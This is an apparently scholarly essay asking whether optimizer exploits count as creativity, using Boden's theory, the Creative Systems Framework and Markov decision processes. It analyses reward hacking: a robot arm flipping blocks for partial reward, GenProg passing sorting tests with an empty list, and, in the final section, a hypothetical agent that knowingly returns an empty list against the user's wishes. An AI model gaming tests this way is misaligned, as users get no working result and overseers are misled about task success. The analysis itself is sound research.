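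Whether the argument succeeds depends on which set of possibilities counts as the conceptual space. Boden's informal descriptions are compatible with both answers. The formal version of her theory helps here because anyone who applies it has to specify the space.

### The Creative Systems Framework

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, set out the formal version, now known as the Creative Systems Framework. Ritchie, in *A closer look at creativity as search*, restated it with simpler mathematics. Ritchie's version has these parts:

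- The *universe*, $\mathcal{U}$, contains every concept anyone could ever conceive, including poems, theorems and designs for food mixers. A particular creative system works within some part of it, $\mathcal{P}$, such as all possible grids of coloured pixels.
- The *acceptability function*, $N$, gives each concept in $\mathcal{P}$ a number from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the norms of its kind.
- The *evaluation function*, $V$, gives each concept a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is.
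- The *traversal strategy*, $Q$, is the method of search. Given $N$ and $V$, it takes a list of the concepts found so far and returns a new list.

Acceptability and value are separate because a text can be recognisably a story and still be a bad one. Ritchie's example is MCGONAGALL, a program that evolves poems. It uses a grammar to determine which texts are acceptable, and it scores them for rhythm and closeness to a given message.

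The *conceptual space*, $C$, contains the concepts that are acceptable enough:

$$C = \{c \in \mathcal{P} \mid N(c) > \alpha\}.$$

Here $c$ is a concept and α is a threshold between 0 and 1. Wiggins sets it at 0.5.

The search starts from the empty concept, ⊤, which is like a blank canvas. The set of concepts it can reach, $K$, is

$$K = \bigcup_{n=0}^{\infty} \text{elements}\big(Q(N,V)^n(\top)\big),$$

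where $n$ is the number of times the system has applied its search method, and "elements" means the individual concepts in the resulting lists. The large ∪ gathers the results of all these steps into one set. Ritchie points out that in this framework a new concept is "reached" and not constructed, because every possible concept already belongs to the universe. That way of speaking suits the view that exploits were there all along.

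Nothing guarantees that the search will stay inside the conceptual space. Wiggins calls it an *aberration* when the search reaches something outside, that is, when the set

$$B = K \setminus C$$

is not empty. The symbol ∖ means "without", so $B$ contains whatever the system can reach that is not acceptable. The kind of aberration depends on how many members of $B$ have a value $V$ above some threshold β. It is *perfect* if all of them do, *productive* if only some do, and *pointless* if none do. Wiggins chose the disapproving word "aberration" deliberately, because the artistic world often greets changes to an accepted style with hostility.

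To describe transformation, the framework adds a second, higher-level system. Its concepts are triples $(N, V, Q)$, each describing a possible creative system, and it has its own standards and its own method of searching through them. According to Ritchie, a search from $(N, V, Q)$ to $(N', V', Q')$ is a transformation if $N'$ differs from $N$. Since $N$ and $N'$ might disagree about only one concept, Ritchie suggests that people who think of transformation as radical may want a stricter definition.

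Wiggins also allows for transforming only the search method. An expert organist can harmonise a tune in Bach's style at first sight, while a beginner struggles to do it at all. Both follow the same rules of harmony but use different techniques. If the beginner finds a better technique, they can reach new harmonies even though the rules have not changed.

The framework therefore distinguishes an aberration, in which the search crosses the boundary of the space, from a transformation, in which the boundary moves. The two are easy to confuse when people talk about breaking rules.

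### The block task with two spaces and two evaluators

In the block-stacking task, the verdict depends on which functions we choose. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every describable sequence of positions for the arm and the blocks, including those the simulator would never produce, such as a block floating up untouched. For the implemented space, $N_{\text{imp}}$ is 1 if the simulator allows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For the intended space, $N_{\text{int}}$ is 1 if the behaviour is of the kind the designers intended, in which a block leaves the table only when the arm is holding it, and 0 if it is not.

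The task also needs two evaluation functions. $V_{\text{obj}}$ is the reward the program gave, 1 for a stack and 0.25 for an apparent grasp. $V_{\text{int}}$ is 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar pair in its test environments for safe behaviour. The agent observes a reward function, while the researchers judge the agent by a performance function it cannot see. Ritchie likewise distinguishes how a system performs in its own terms from how it performs by independent measures, such as human judgement.

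| Behaviour | $N_{\text{imp}}$ | $N_{\text{int}}$ | $V_{\text{obj}}$ | $V_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold the block and never stack it | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Flip the block | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Make the block float up untouched | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose training can reach the first three behaviours, and a behaviour counts as valued if it scores above β = 0.2. The flip then has a different description under each pair of functions.

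| | Judged by the objective | Judged by the designers' intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Implemented space** | Exploration that finds something valued | Exploration that finds nothing of value |
| **Intended space** | Perfect aberration | Pointless aberration |

The aberration in the lower left is perfect because the flip is the only behaviour the agent reaches outside the intended space, and it is valued. If the agent also learned to sweep the block off the table for no reward, the aberration would only be productive. With Wiggins's usual threshold of 0.5, a reward of 0.25 would be too low to count as valued, and the flip would be a pointless aberration even when judged by the objective.

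Before the loophole arose, Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack. Good solutions existed, but the search never found one. Wiggins calls this *generative uninspiration* and would usually treat it by changing the search technique. Popov and colleagues instead changed the evaluation function by adding partial rewards, one of which contained the loophole.

### Why the implemented space gives the same answer every time

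The top row of the second table supports the view that the agent only explored, but it would support that view for any behaviour. An optimizer can only do what the simulator allows, so everything it reaches lies inside the implemented space. The set $B$ is therefore always empty, and the verdict is the same for every exploit.

Wiggins makes the related point that if a conceptual space contained everything in the universe, a creator could reach any idea by exploration, and transformation would be unnecessary. A similar problem arises if the conceptual space is everything that the underlying machinery permits. Given the brain he had, Kekulé was presumably capable of thinking of a ring before he did so. If that is enough to make the ring part of his conceptual space, he only explored, and Boden loses her standard example of transformation.

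A defender of the view can reply that Kekulé had accepted the rule he dropped, while the agent had never accepted any rule about how blocks leave the table. Boden sometimes describes transformation in a way that supports this reply. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), she says the deepest creativity involves someone thinking something they could not have thought before, given the conceptual spaces in their own mind. If the space must be in the creator's mind, the designers' assumptions are irrelevant to whether the agent transformed it.

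Wiggins, however, says that the norms, which he calls acceptability rules, must be in some sense external to a creative agent, and he supposes that a society of agents agrees on them. He characterises the individual agent by its search method. By this standard, the assumptions that roboticists share about picking up blocks are a better candidate for $N$ than anything inside the agent. Boden's later essay therefore supports the defender, but the framework that makes her theory precise does not.

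Calling the flip an aberration is consistent with both points. Ritchie allows a search method to ignore $N$, so the agent need not have held the designers' rule, or any rule, to go outside their space. Going outside the space did not change it. A transformation would have required someone to adopt a new $N$, and the agent did not do that.

People sometimes change the space after an optimizer finds a loophole. When a search produces concepts outside the acceptable space, which Wiggins calls aberration, he recommends extending the space to include them if they are all valued. If none are, he recommends changing the search method so that it stops producing them. Lehman and colleagues in effect extend the space when they accept the elbow-walking robot's gait as legitimate. Researchers who want stacked blocks would instead want the search to stop producing the flip, though in practice they often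 correct the reward and let training change the search.

*Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, by Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), gives a way to describe the change in the designers' thinking. They imagine a customer who keeps naming songs that belong to a genre called "grey music", while the assistant in the record shop tries to work out what the genre is. The customer's genre is fixed, and the authors call it the *platonic* conceptual space. The assistant has only a *hypothetical* space, which may change with each song. If $M(\sigma)$ is the hypothesis that a learner $M$ forms from a sequence of experiences σ, then a further item $a$ is *transformative* when

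$$M(\sigma) \neq M(\sigma \diamond a),$$

where $\sigma \diamond a$ is the same sequence with $a$ added at the end.

A researcher who runs an optimizer is in much the same position as the assistant. The implemented space is fixed, the researcher has a hypothesis about it, and each result is an example of what the space contains. In these terms, the flip was transformative if it changed what Popov and colleagues believed about their task. It might not have been transformative for someone who had already seen a similar failure, since the definition depends on the learner and their past experience.

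Espírito Santo and colleagues also prove that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for an item to be transformative. A stubborn learner keeps the same hypothesis whatever happens, so no new item is transformative for it. Another learner may lose confidence gradually and give up a hypothesis only when a familiar item turns up again. Researchers can behave like either learner. One dismisses every strange score as noise, while another ignores the first strange score and looks for a bug after the second.

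### The same learning in a Markov decision process

So far we have counted the agent's learning only as search. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, examine whether learning can also transform a space that belongs to the agent. They note that people increasingly call programs such as AlphaGo creative, usually based on intuition. They want to connect such judgements to Boden's theory.

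A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the problems that reinforcement learning solves. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability $P(x' \mid x, u)$ that taking action $u$ in state $x$ leads to state $x'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy, $\pi(u \mid x)$, is the probability that it chooses action $u$ in state $x$.

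Applying the Creative Systems Framework requires deciding what in this model counts as a concept. Lahikainen and colleagues list eleven candidates and work out three in detail. They assume that any transformation must come from the agent, which can change its policy but not the states, actions, transition probabilities or reward.

| What counts as a concept | The conceptual space | Can there be an aberration? | Can the agent change the space? |
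|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Every state in the process | No | No |
| A transition from one state to the next | Transitions that are likely enough under the current policy | Yes, an unlikely transition | Yes, by changing its policy |
| A trajectory, or series of transitions | Trajectories that are likely enough under the current policy | Yes, an unlikely trajectory | Yes, by changing its policy |

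If concepts are states, the result is consistent with the view that exploits only explore. An upside-down block is one of the simulator's states, so it is in the space from the start. A new policy may visit different states, which Wiggins would count as a change of search method, but it cannot add new ones. Lahikainen and colleagues see this as a weakness of the mapping, because it rules out the kind of creativity Boden considers deepest.

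They suggest fixing this by defining the conceptual space as the agent's own model of the possible states. An agent whose model left out upside-down blocks could then transform its space by adding them. This fix would not work for the agent that flipped the block, because Popov and colleagues used a model-free method, in which the agent learns what to do without building a model of how the world responds.

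If concepts are transitions, the acceptability of a step from $x$ to $x'$ by action $u$ is the probability that the agent takes the action and that the action has this result:

$$N(x,u,x') = \pi(u \mid x)\,P(x' \mid x,u).$$

Suppose the arm is touching the block, its policy gives it a 2% chance of making a certain pushing movement, and that movement turns the block over half the time (the numbers are invented). The acceptability of this transition is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. This is below a threshold of α = 0.05, so the transition lies outside the conceptual space and the first flip is an aberration. The flip earns a reward, and training makes the movement more common until the policy chooses it 80% of the time. The acceptability is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which puts the flip inside the space. The agent has transformed its conceptual space without any change to the simulator. Under Lahikainen and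 colleagues' definition, this is transformational creativity because the new transition is also rewarded.

An agent that learns to grasp the block properly passes the same test, and so does almost any agent that learns to do well something it used to do rarely, so the result barely distinguishes the loophole from ordinary learning. Lahikainen and colleagues defend associating a policy with a conceptual space by comparing the policy to a style of thinking, which is how Boden describes such spaces. But the policy belongs to a single agent halfway through its training, not to a social group as Boden's styles do. The mapping also counts any change that moves a transition across the threshold as a transformation, although Boden reserves that term for fundamental changes.

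If concepts are trajectories, a trajectory's acceptability is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, which makes the threshold hard to choose. An attempt in the block task lasted 150 steps. If each transition had a probability of 0.9, the whole attempt would have a probability of 0.9¹⁵⁰, or about 1 in 7 million. Unless the threshold were tiny, every full attempt would be an aberration, even the most ordinary. The arm's movements also vary continuously, so either of these mappings would require grouping similar movements before assigning them probabilities.

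Lahikainen and colleagues set aside the option of treating whole policies as concepts. Under that option, finding a new and valuable policy would be exploratory creativity, which they say is essentially what any method for solving these problems does. They think finding such a policy looks more like the higher level of search that Wiggins and Ritchie describe. Colin and colleagues had chosen this option in 2016, in a model that breaks a task into smaller parts, and had put policies at the lower level. Learning to flip the block would thus be ordinary exploration in Colin and colleagues' scheme and closer to transformation in Lahikainen and colleagues', although the agent, the simulator and the training would be identical.

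The mathematics does not settle which mapping is right, but it shows that the claim "the optimizer changed no rule" is incomplete unless it specifies what the rules govern. The claim is true if they govern which states a simulator allows, but false if they govern which behaviour an agent is likely to produce.

### One exploit of each kind

Each of Boden's three kinds of creativity loosely matches an exploit. The matches below apply her definitions to cases from earlier sections, and of these cases she discusses only the radio herself.

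In Hoang's test, a language-model agent used a chess engine to win at chess. This is the nearest thing to a combinational exploit, because it joined two familiar things, a game the agent had to win and a program it found in its environment, in a way that makes immediate sense. It is a weak example of creativity because people have long cheated at chess this way, and Hoang's experiment leaves it unclear whether the agent exploited a loophole at all.

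A language model is at least a plausible candidate for combinational creativity. In 2009, Boden considered this the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers, because no program had an ordinary adult's rich stock of concepts. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of human writing, whereas an algorithm that evolves switch settings has no comparable stock of ideas to combine.

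The clearest exploratory exploit is the arm that held on to the block and never stacked it. Popov and colleagues had grasping in mind, since they rewarded it as a step towards stacking. The behaviour therefore lies inside both the intended space and the implemented one, and the agent broke no assumption about how blocks move. The loophole was entirely in the reward. The robot that cleans only the attic is similar, because its owner did want the attic cleaned, though not only the attic. Such cases show that an optimizer can game its specification without doing anything its designers thought impossible.

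The evolved radio is the best candidate for transformation, because it used something that no description of the circuit had included. In the framework's terms, even the radio was at first an aberration from the space of circuits that engineers normally consider. It led to a transformation when Bird and Layzell changed their view of what could count as a component.

### Whether transformation is a separate kind

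If transformation is only exploration one level up, it may not matter much whether an exploit counts as exploration or transformation. Boden reads Wiggins as saying there is no real distinction, and replies that transformation changes some of the initial rules of the search space, while exploration changes none. Her example is evolutionary programs, where the rules for mutation change other rules but stay the same themselves.

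Boden's reply is correct, but Wiggins does not deny it. His higher level describes changes to the rules of the lower one, and he says the distinction between the two kinds of creativity is valid. He even adds a condition that Boden does not impose, that a creator searching through possible rules must be in some sense aware of the rules it is using. He would classify a happy accident separately, as "serendipitous" creativity. By that standard, most optimizers could not transform any space we chose.

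Wiggins and Boden disagree about whether transformation is more significant than exploration. Wiggins imagines someone who changes the rules so that the space gains exactly one new, unremarkable concept. He compares this with finding a concept that was always in the space but was extremely hard to reach, which seems to be the greater achievement. Two cases in this debate fit his comparison well. GenProg's empty list broke an assumption and led to nothing further. Move 37 was a legal move in a game whose rules nobody changed, and it is among the most admired things a computer has done. So even if every exploit only explores, showing that exploration is less significant would take a separate argument.

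Others think exploration and transformation differ in degree. Thornton (2007), in *How thinking inside the box can become thinking outside the box*, treats them as a continuum, partly to make Boden's theory more useful to programmers. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, also consider the difference quantitative. Their program, DeLeNoX, designs spaceships for arcade games under fixed constraints. For example, each ship must be in one piece and fill at least half the height and width of its image. The program looks for ships that differ as much as possible from one another, uses the results to learn a new measure of difference, and then searches again. It never breaks a constraint. Every ship it finds in a later round was possible in the first, but some were so unlikely that it would hardly ever have found them.

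This view judges an exploit by how unlikely it was beforehand rather than by whether a rule forbade it. Random movements of the arm almost never produced a stack, while turning a block over is much simpler. Stacking, the intended solution, was therefore probably further from the agent's starting point than flipping the block was, so by this measure it was the more transformational of the two.

In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden says that the better defined a space is, the clearer the distinction between exploring and transforming it can be. This helps to explain why people disagree about exploits. A simulator is about as well defined as a space can be, so an exploit plainly explores that space. But the designers' expectations are mostly unwritten, so how far an exploit departs from them is a matter of judgement.

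Luke and Cronin argue in *Transformation Is All You Need* (2026) that exploratory creativity is not a useful notion even for human beings, because "it's just exploration". Models of it mostly reduce to search and optimization, which engineers have studied for over a century. If Luke and Cronin are right, and finding an exploit is only exploration, then calling the exploit creative adds nothing to saying that an optimizer found it.

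Luke and Cronin's argument is mainly about what would help AI research. Engineers already know a great deal about search, which is a good reason not to expect new algorithms from the idea of exploratory creativity. It is a weaker reason to deny that searching can be creative, since Boden counts even most of Mozart's work as exploration. Luke and Cronin also admit that creativity may largely be a way for people to get around their biases and limited memory, in which case computers might have little need of it.

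Their account of transformation also does not require anyone to break a rule. They reject the idea that some concepts are invalid, and say that a ring of carbon atoms was simply too unusual for Kekulé to be likely to think of it. A transformation changes the *topology* of the space, by which they mean roughly how probable each new idea is, given the ideas one has already had. This happens in everyday life too, as when a golf teacher tells a pupil to hold the club as if it were a bird.

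On this account, whether an exploit is creative depends on who changed the probabilities, not on whether it was possible all along, since everything anyone has ever thought of was possible all along. In the five-in-a-row tournament, the network's exponential output units made enormous coordinates easy to produce. With ordinary output units, a move a million squares away would still have been legal, but evolution would have been much less likely to find it. The change in topology therefore came from the student who chose the output units, not from evolution.

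## The case that search without understanding cannot be creative

Someone walking through a studio accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. Pearson and colleagues quote this example from the philosopher Berys Gaut, who says the person was lucky, not creative. If Gaut is right, novelty and value are not enough for creativity, and an exploit that has both might be no more creative than the spilt paint, depending on how the optimizer found it.

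### Gaut's conditions and the arguments for them

Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, accept that a creative product must be new and valuable, and add that it must come about in the right kind of way. They think the right way involves agency. Gaut calls his version of this condition *flair*. Someone who acts with flair:

- has a purpose, so the result is not an accident
- understands the domain, and does not just apply information about it mechanically
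- uses judgement, for example about whether a rule suits the case at hand
- evaluates the work along the way, and knows when to continue, change course or stop.

Stokes has a sparser version, on which a creative thing must be the non-accidental result of agency.

GenProg, which "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, does badly by these standards. It evaluated each candidate only by running the tests, and it could not check whether the tests measured the right thing. The empty list was less accidental than the spilt paint, since GenProg kept it because it passed, but that would still not be enough for Gaut. *Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) quotes his remark that an oyster that produces a new pearl is not creative, because we praise only agents and their products.

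Paul and Stokes offer three arguments for requiring agency, and admit that none is conclusive alone. The first concerns how people justify calling something creative. If Maggie says that Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* is creative and Phil asks why, she will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he was trying to express. The second is about language. It sounds like nonsense to call a sunset creative, and it is odd to say that Picasso's *Guernica* is creative but nobody is responsible for it. Third, they imagine a world whose inhabitants produce artworks and inventions by instinct, as easily as we breathe, and they think this world would contain no creativity.

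Maggie's answer supports the view that process matters, but not the view that the process must involve an agent. Lehman and colleagues also justify calling evolution creative partly by describing how it found its solutions.

The argument from language depends on what people call creative. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, show readers striking images by an "up-and-coming" artist and then reveal that the artist is a program. They expect readers to go on admiring the images but hesitate to call the program creative. Pearson and colleagues, however, found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, and more common in news too. They concede that some writers may use the phrase to deny that AI is creative. It can also mean AI for creative work, so the counts are weak evidence that people consider AI creative.

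The argument from an imaginary world is the most interesting of the three, but that world leaves out search as well as intention. Paul and Stokes say that its inhabitants produce by instinct what we produce "by labour and failure and deliberation". If the world seems to lack creativity, that may be because nobody in it has to search for anything. Optimizers do have to search, and they fail constantly. A better test would be a world in which things without intentions try many possibilities, discard most of them and slowly arrive at something good. Intuitions about that world are much less clear, and it resembles our own before any animals could form intentions.

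### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works like evolution, through *blind variation and selective retention*. The mind produces ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keeps the ones that do. Dean Keith Simonton developed the theory further. According to Paul and Stokes, he treats blindness as a matter of degree, from random guesswork to search guided by rules of thumb.

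Currie and Turner describe a songwriter who haphazardly writes down ideas for hundreds of lyrics and works a few into a song. On Campbell's view, this is creative because the songwriter generates and tests ideas, and the songwriter's intentions are not essential. Gaut could reply that the songwriter exercises agency by choosing among the lyrics with purpose and judgement. GenProg has nothing comparable, because its tests stay the same whatever it finds.

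Blindness is not the same as randomness. A thief who tries every combination of a lock in order uses no randomness, but is blind because the order has nothing to do with which combination is right. A procedure is fully blind if its chance of producing a candidate does not depend on whether that candidate would succeed. The following ratio, which is not Campbell's or Simonton's own, is a simple way to measure how far a procedure is from being blind:

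$$S = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the procedure picks the candidate})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{pure chance picks the candidate})}.$$

Pure chance gives every available candidate the same probability. If *S* is 1, the procedure does no better than chance, and a higher *S* means it is more "sighted".

**Mutation.** When an evolutionary algorithm randomly changes a parent, *S* is about 1 if the change is compared with other possible changes to the same parent. Layzell's algorithm, for example, was no more likely to flip a useful switch on his motherboard than a useless one. But *S* is far higher if the resulting circuit is compared with every possible wiring of the board, because transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, while a small change to a circuit that already oscillates may well leave it working. The surviving parents preserve earlier changes that worked,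 but nothing in the algorithm predicts which new ones will. Currie and Turner similarly argue that evolution in nature is not random even if mutation is, because selection favours variants that suit their surroundings.

Suppose an untrained reinforcement-learning agent chooses with equal probability among 100 movements, only one of which earns a reward. It succeeds 1% of the time, so *S* is 1. If training raises the probability of the rewarded movement to 80%, *S* rises to 80, although the agent still chooses at random. The noise that Popov and colleagues added to their robot arm's actions was blind throughout, but it varied movements that the policy already favoured.

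**Gradient updates.** Most reinforcement learning on neural networks does not try out random changes to the parameters θ and keep the good ones. It calculates which small change would help. For a task with a single decision, the calculation in its simplest form is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\right],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which changing the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Each action that the agent tries pulls the parameters towards making that action more likely, and a larger reward pulls harder. This is much less blind than mutation. But only actions that the agent has tried contribute to the estimate, so blind sampling still limits what it can learn, as it did when Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack.

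Language-model agents have a further advantage because they have already learned from human writing which kinds of idea tend to work. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how copies of an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing. Some copies searched for existing ideas, while others proposed new ones, combined and tested them, or supervised the work. This process is variation and selection, but the variation is far from guesswork.

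Optimizers therefore range from nearly blind to well informed. This difference has limited bearing on Gaut's argument, because even gradient updates, the least blind of the three mechanisms, have no purpose on their own. But anyone who cites random mutation to deny that evolution is creative needs a different reason to deny that a system trained by gradients is creative.

### Creativity without agency

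Currie and Turner accept that evolution has no goals and no understanding, but they think it can still be creative. Their main example is the ceratopsids, the group of dinosaurs that includes *Triceratops*, whose skulls evolved a wide variety of horns and frills. Currie and Turner find evolutionary counterparts to all three of Boden's kinds of creativity. Sexual reproduction combines existing genes, and selection explores the possible forms of an animal. Occasionally, a change such as the origin of many-celled bodies makes a new range of forms possible.

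They propose an "evolutionary flair" to replace Gaut's version. A process has it if it works in these ways, is sensitive to its context, behaves spontaneously (which they link to unpredictability), and prompts people to ask how it produced its results. GenProg arguably qualifies, since it explored possible repairs, the tests shaped the outcome, an empty list was unexpected, and people wanted to know how it had passed.

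Gaut himself says that imagination can be a *vehicle* for creativity without being essential to it. Currie and Turner say the same about purpose and understanding. People often use them to create, but other things can create without them. They think we lose little by dropping the agency requirement, only creativity's link with praise and blame.

Besides earning praise, understanding helps with new cases. Someone who understands why an empty list passes a test of sorting could predict that other careless tests have similar gaps, while GenProg would have to start a new search for each one. Skill might provide some of this flexibility without understanding. Helliwell, in *Can AI create with flair*, argues that AI can have flair if skill is an acceptable substitute for understanding, and asks whether skill can really exist without it. AlphaGo suggests that it can, up to a point, since it played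 Go brilliantly but could not adapt to the Tibetan variant.

Pearson and colleagues think that when we call something creative, we infer that its internal organisation would let it produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances too. Intentions are good evidence of this ability, especially in people, but not the only evidence, so this account keeps what is useful about understanding without requiring intentions. We have no reason to expect a second good picture from the person who spilt the paint. On this view, we can learn little about an optimizer from one exploit, but more from a long series of different ones.

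Currie and Turner also sketch the more radical proposal that a process is creative if its products are worth engaging with aesthetically and become more so when we learn how they arose. They accept that this makes the spilt paint creative, though nobody deserves praise for it, and they are willing to say the same of the geological processes behind a beautiful volcanic landscape. That is a large concession, because the paint was supposed to be a clear example of something that isn't creative. Their more modest suggestion is to recognise two related concepts, intentional and non-intentional creativity. The elbow-walking robot's gait could then be non-intentionally creative even if the algorithm deserves no credit for it.

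### Functionalist and ontological creativity

Franceschelli and Musolesi draw a similar distinction for language-model agents in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (April 2026). *Functionalist* creativity depends on observable features of the output, such as whether it is new, valuable and surprising. *Ontological* creativity depends on the process, on the creator as a person, and on how the work relates to its social surroundings. They argue that agents have functionalist creativity, though not at its highest level, but lack ontological creativity.

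Franceschelli and Musolesi base this on how agents work. A language model writes some "reasoning" and a command, software runs the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. They acknowledge that this loop meets some requirements that a language model alone does not. An agent can evaluate its work before returning it and respond to its environment and to other agents.

Franceschelli and Musolesi find three things missing in agents. Agents have no intrinsic motivation, because they work only on problems that come from outside. Their experience in one task does not change the underlying model. And they are not intentional agents with personalities of their own, which Franceschelli and Musolesi connect to the absence of consciousness.

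Turturean's proof illustrates the first gap, because a person chose the problem and built the software in which the model's copies worked. The second gap seems less important for creativity. Someone with severe amnesia could compose a good tune and forget it by the evening, and the tune would be just as creative. The third gap is essentially Gaut's requirement with consciousness added.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also set a limit on functionalist creativity, saying that language-model agents cannot approach transformational creativity because they choose each word and action by sampling from a model of human language. Agents can interpolate between the examples they have seen or extrapolate beyond them, but they cannot *hyperpolate*, or go outside the dimensions in which the examples vary. If the examples were towns along a road, interpolation would find a place between two of them, extrapolation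 would continue past the last one, and hyperpolation would leave the road. They argue that even an agent that writes its own tools stays within these limits, because the same language model writes the tools.

This argument is weak if a language model's existing space includes every sequence of words it could produce. The model gives some probability, however small, to almost any sequence, including ones that no human has written. It could therefore never transform that space, but by the same standard neither could Kekulé. Franceschelli and Musolesi make the narrower prediction that a model of human language will not *in practice* produce anything that departs so far from what exists. Mathematicians now have evidence that bears on this prediction.

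### The Unique Games proof and other mathematics

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area. That makes it a case of combinational creativity, which fits the prediction well. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

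The Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case for Franceschelli and Musolesi. Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002. The conjecture is, roughly, that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if you will settle for a poor approximation (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). On October 6, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models. That night the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, texted her husband, Scott Aaronson, about the paper. She complained that it was horribly written, but said that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Aaronson published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

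A code here is a way of writing an answer with so much redundancy that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. The noise test checks what happens when some of the symbols change at random. Moshkovitz noted that this was neither the long code nor the short code, two known constructions. She still thought a proof might use another code, which she found more natural.

These were first impressions, but a later survey supports them. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 groups of papers in the release and rated the main device in each. The device in the Unique Games proof received the highest grade, "new", meaning that a literature search found no precedent for it, though its parts may be classical. It uses noise that rarely changes an honest decoder's output but that a broad class of linear functions detects, so the proof can apply an earlier theorem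 unchanged. The ratings are provisional, and AI systems did the initial reading and searching.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents cannot produce anything that departs from existing ideas. It is less certain that it amounts to transformation. Dor Minzer and two students at MIT had proved a weaker result a few months earlier, and according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they also used a new error-correcting code. If specialists in this field regularly try to invent codes, a very strange code might be a brilliant find within their usual way of working.

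Another result comes closer to Boden's description of an idea that had seemed impossible. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. Mathematicians now think that paper was wrong, and one of them expects a "little bit of a zoo" as people generalise the new construction. Like Kekulé's ring, the discovery removed a restriction people had accepted and gave them something to explore. However, the restriction was a mistaken theorem, and finding a counterexample to one is a normal part of mathematics.

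Franceschelli and Musolesi say they would be convinced by, for example, a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style, or a new non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in Xie's selection reaches that level. Xie found many established methods in new settings, but no new foundational theory. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, OpenAI's Noam Brown similarly says that the company's model Astra was not "building new branches of mathematics" or posing interesting new conjectures, and that it had failed at other major problems. His point about other major problems is now out of date, since Anthropic's models have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

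The absence of new theories is only weak evidence that agents cannot produce them. Xie chose the 38 groups because they addressed prominent existing problems, which are a poor place to look for new questions. Xie also used one of the devices, a lemma from a paper about circuits with three layers, to prove a limit on circuits with any fixed number of layers. So agents can produce ideas that have no known precedent and that lead to further results. It remains unclear whether they can found a new field, but if transformation requires that, few human mathematicians achieve it either.

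None of this bears directly on ontological creativity, because a proof can contain a wholly new idea whether or not its author was conscious, intended to find it or cared about the problem.

### An agent that writes down the loophole

Unlike GenProg, language-model agents can describe what they are doing as they do it. An agent given GenProg's task could read the tests and write that they check only whether the output is in order, so an empty list would pass. It could add that the user wants a program that really sorts but that it will return an empty list anyway, and then do so.

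The agent gets the same result as GenProg but appears to satisfy more of Gaut's conditions. The verdicts below are this report's, reached by applying his conditions to the two cases.

| Condition | GenProg | The agent that states the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No | Apparently, since it names an end and chooses a means to it |
| Understanding | No | Partly, since it explains why the empty list passes |
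| Judgement | No, it treats every test score alike | Yes, if it would have acted differently under better tests |
| Evaluation along the way | Only by a fixed score | Yes, it compares the result with what the tests and the user want |
| Responsibility for the result | No | Open |

The agent also seems to meet Livingston's requirement that a creator use the means intentionally. But all of this depends on the written reasoning affecting the action. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe such reasoning as text that the model predicts will come next. That may be true, but the text then becomes part of the input for the next step, so it can affect what the agent does. Researchers could check by deleting or changing the sentence about the tests. If the agent still returned an empty list, the sentence would be poor evidence of purpose. They could also change the tests to count the numbers in the output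 and see whether the agent's explanation helps it adapt.

Experiments like these could establish that the agent acts on reasons in a functional sense, but not that it has beliefs and desires, which many philosophers consider necessary for intentional action. *Creativity, Agency, and AI* sets out the argument against AI creativity that follows from this requirement, but maintains that the argument is less straightforward than it looks.

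It is also an open question whose purpose the agent serves. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, observe that creative programs generally cannot explain why they are being creative without ultimately referring to their designer's values and goals. An exploit complicates this, because the agent in the example knowingly does something the user does not want. Its behaviour can still be traced to people, but to the objective they programmed rather than to what they intended. Employees also pursue goals that others have set, sometimes by gaming their targets, and we don't usually conclude that they have no purposes of their own. But an employee can also want things for reasons unrelated to the job, and it is unclear whether the agent can.

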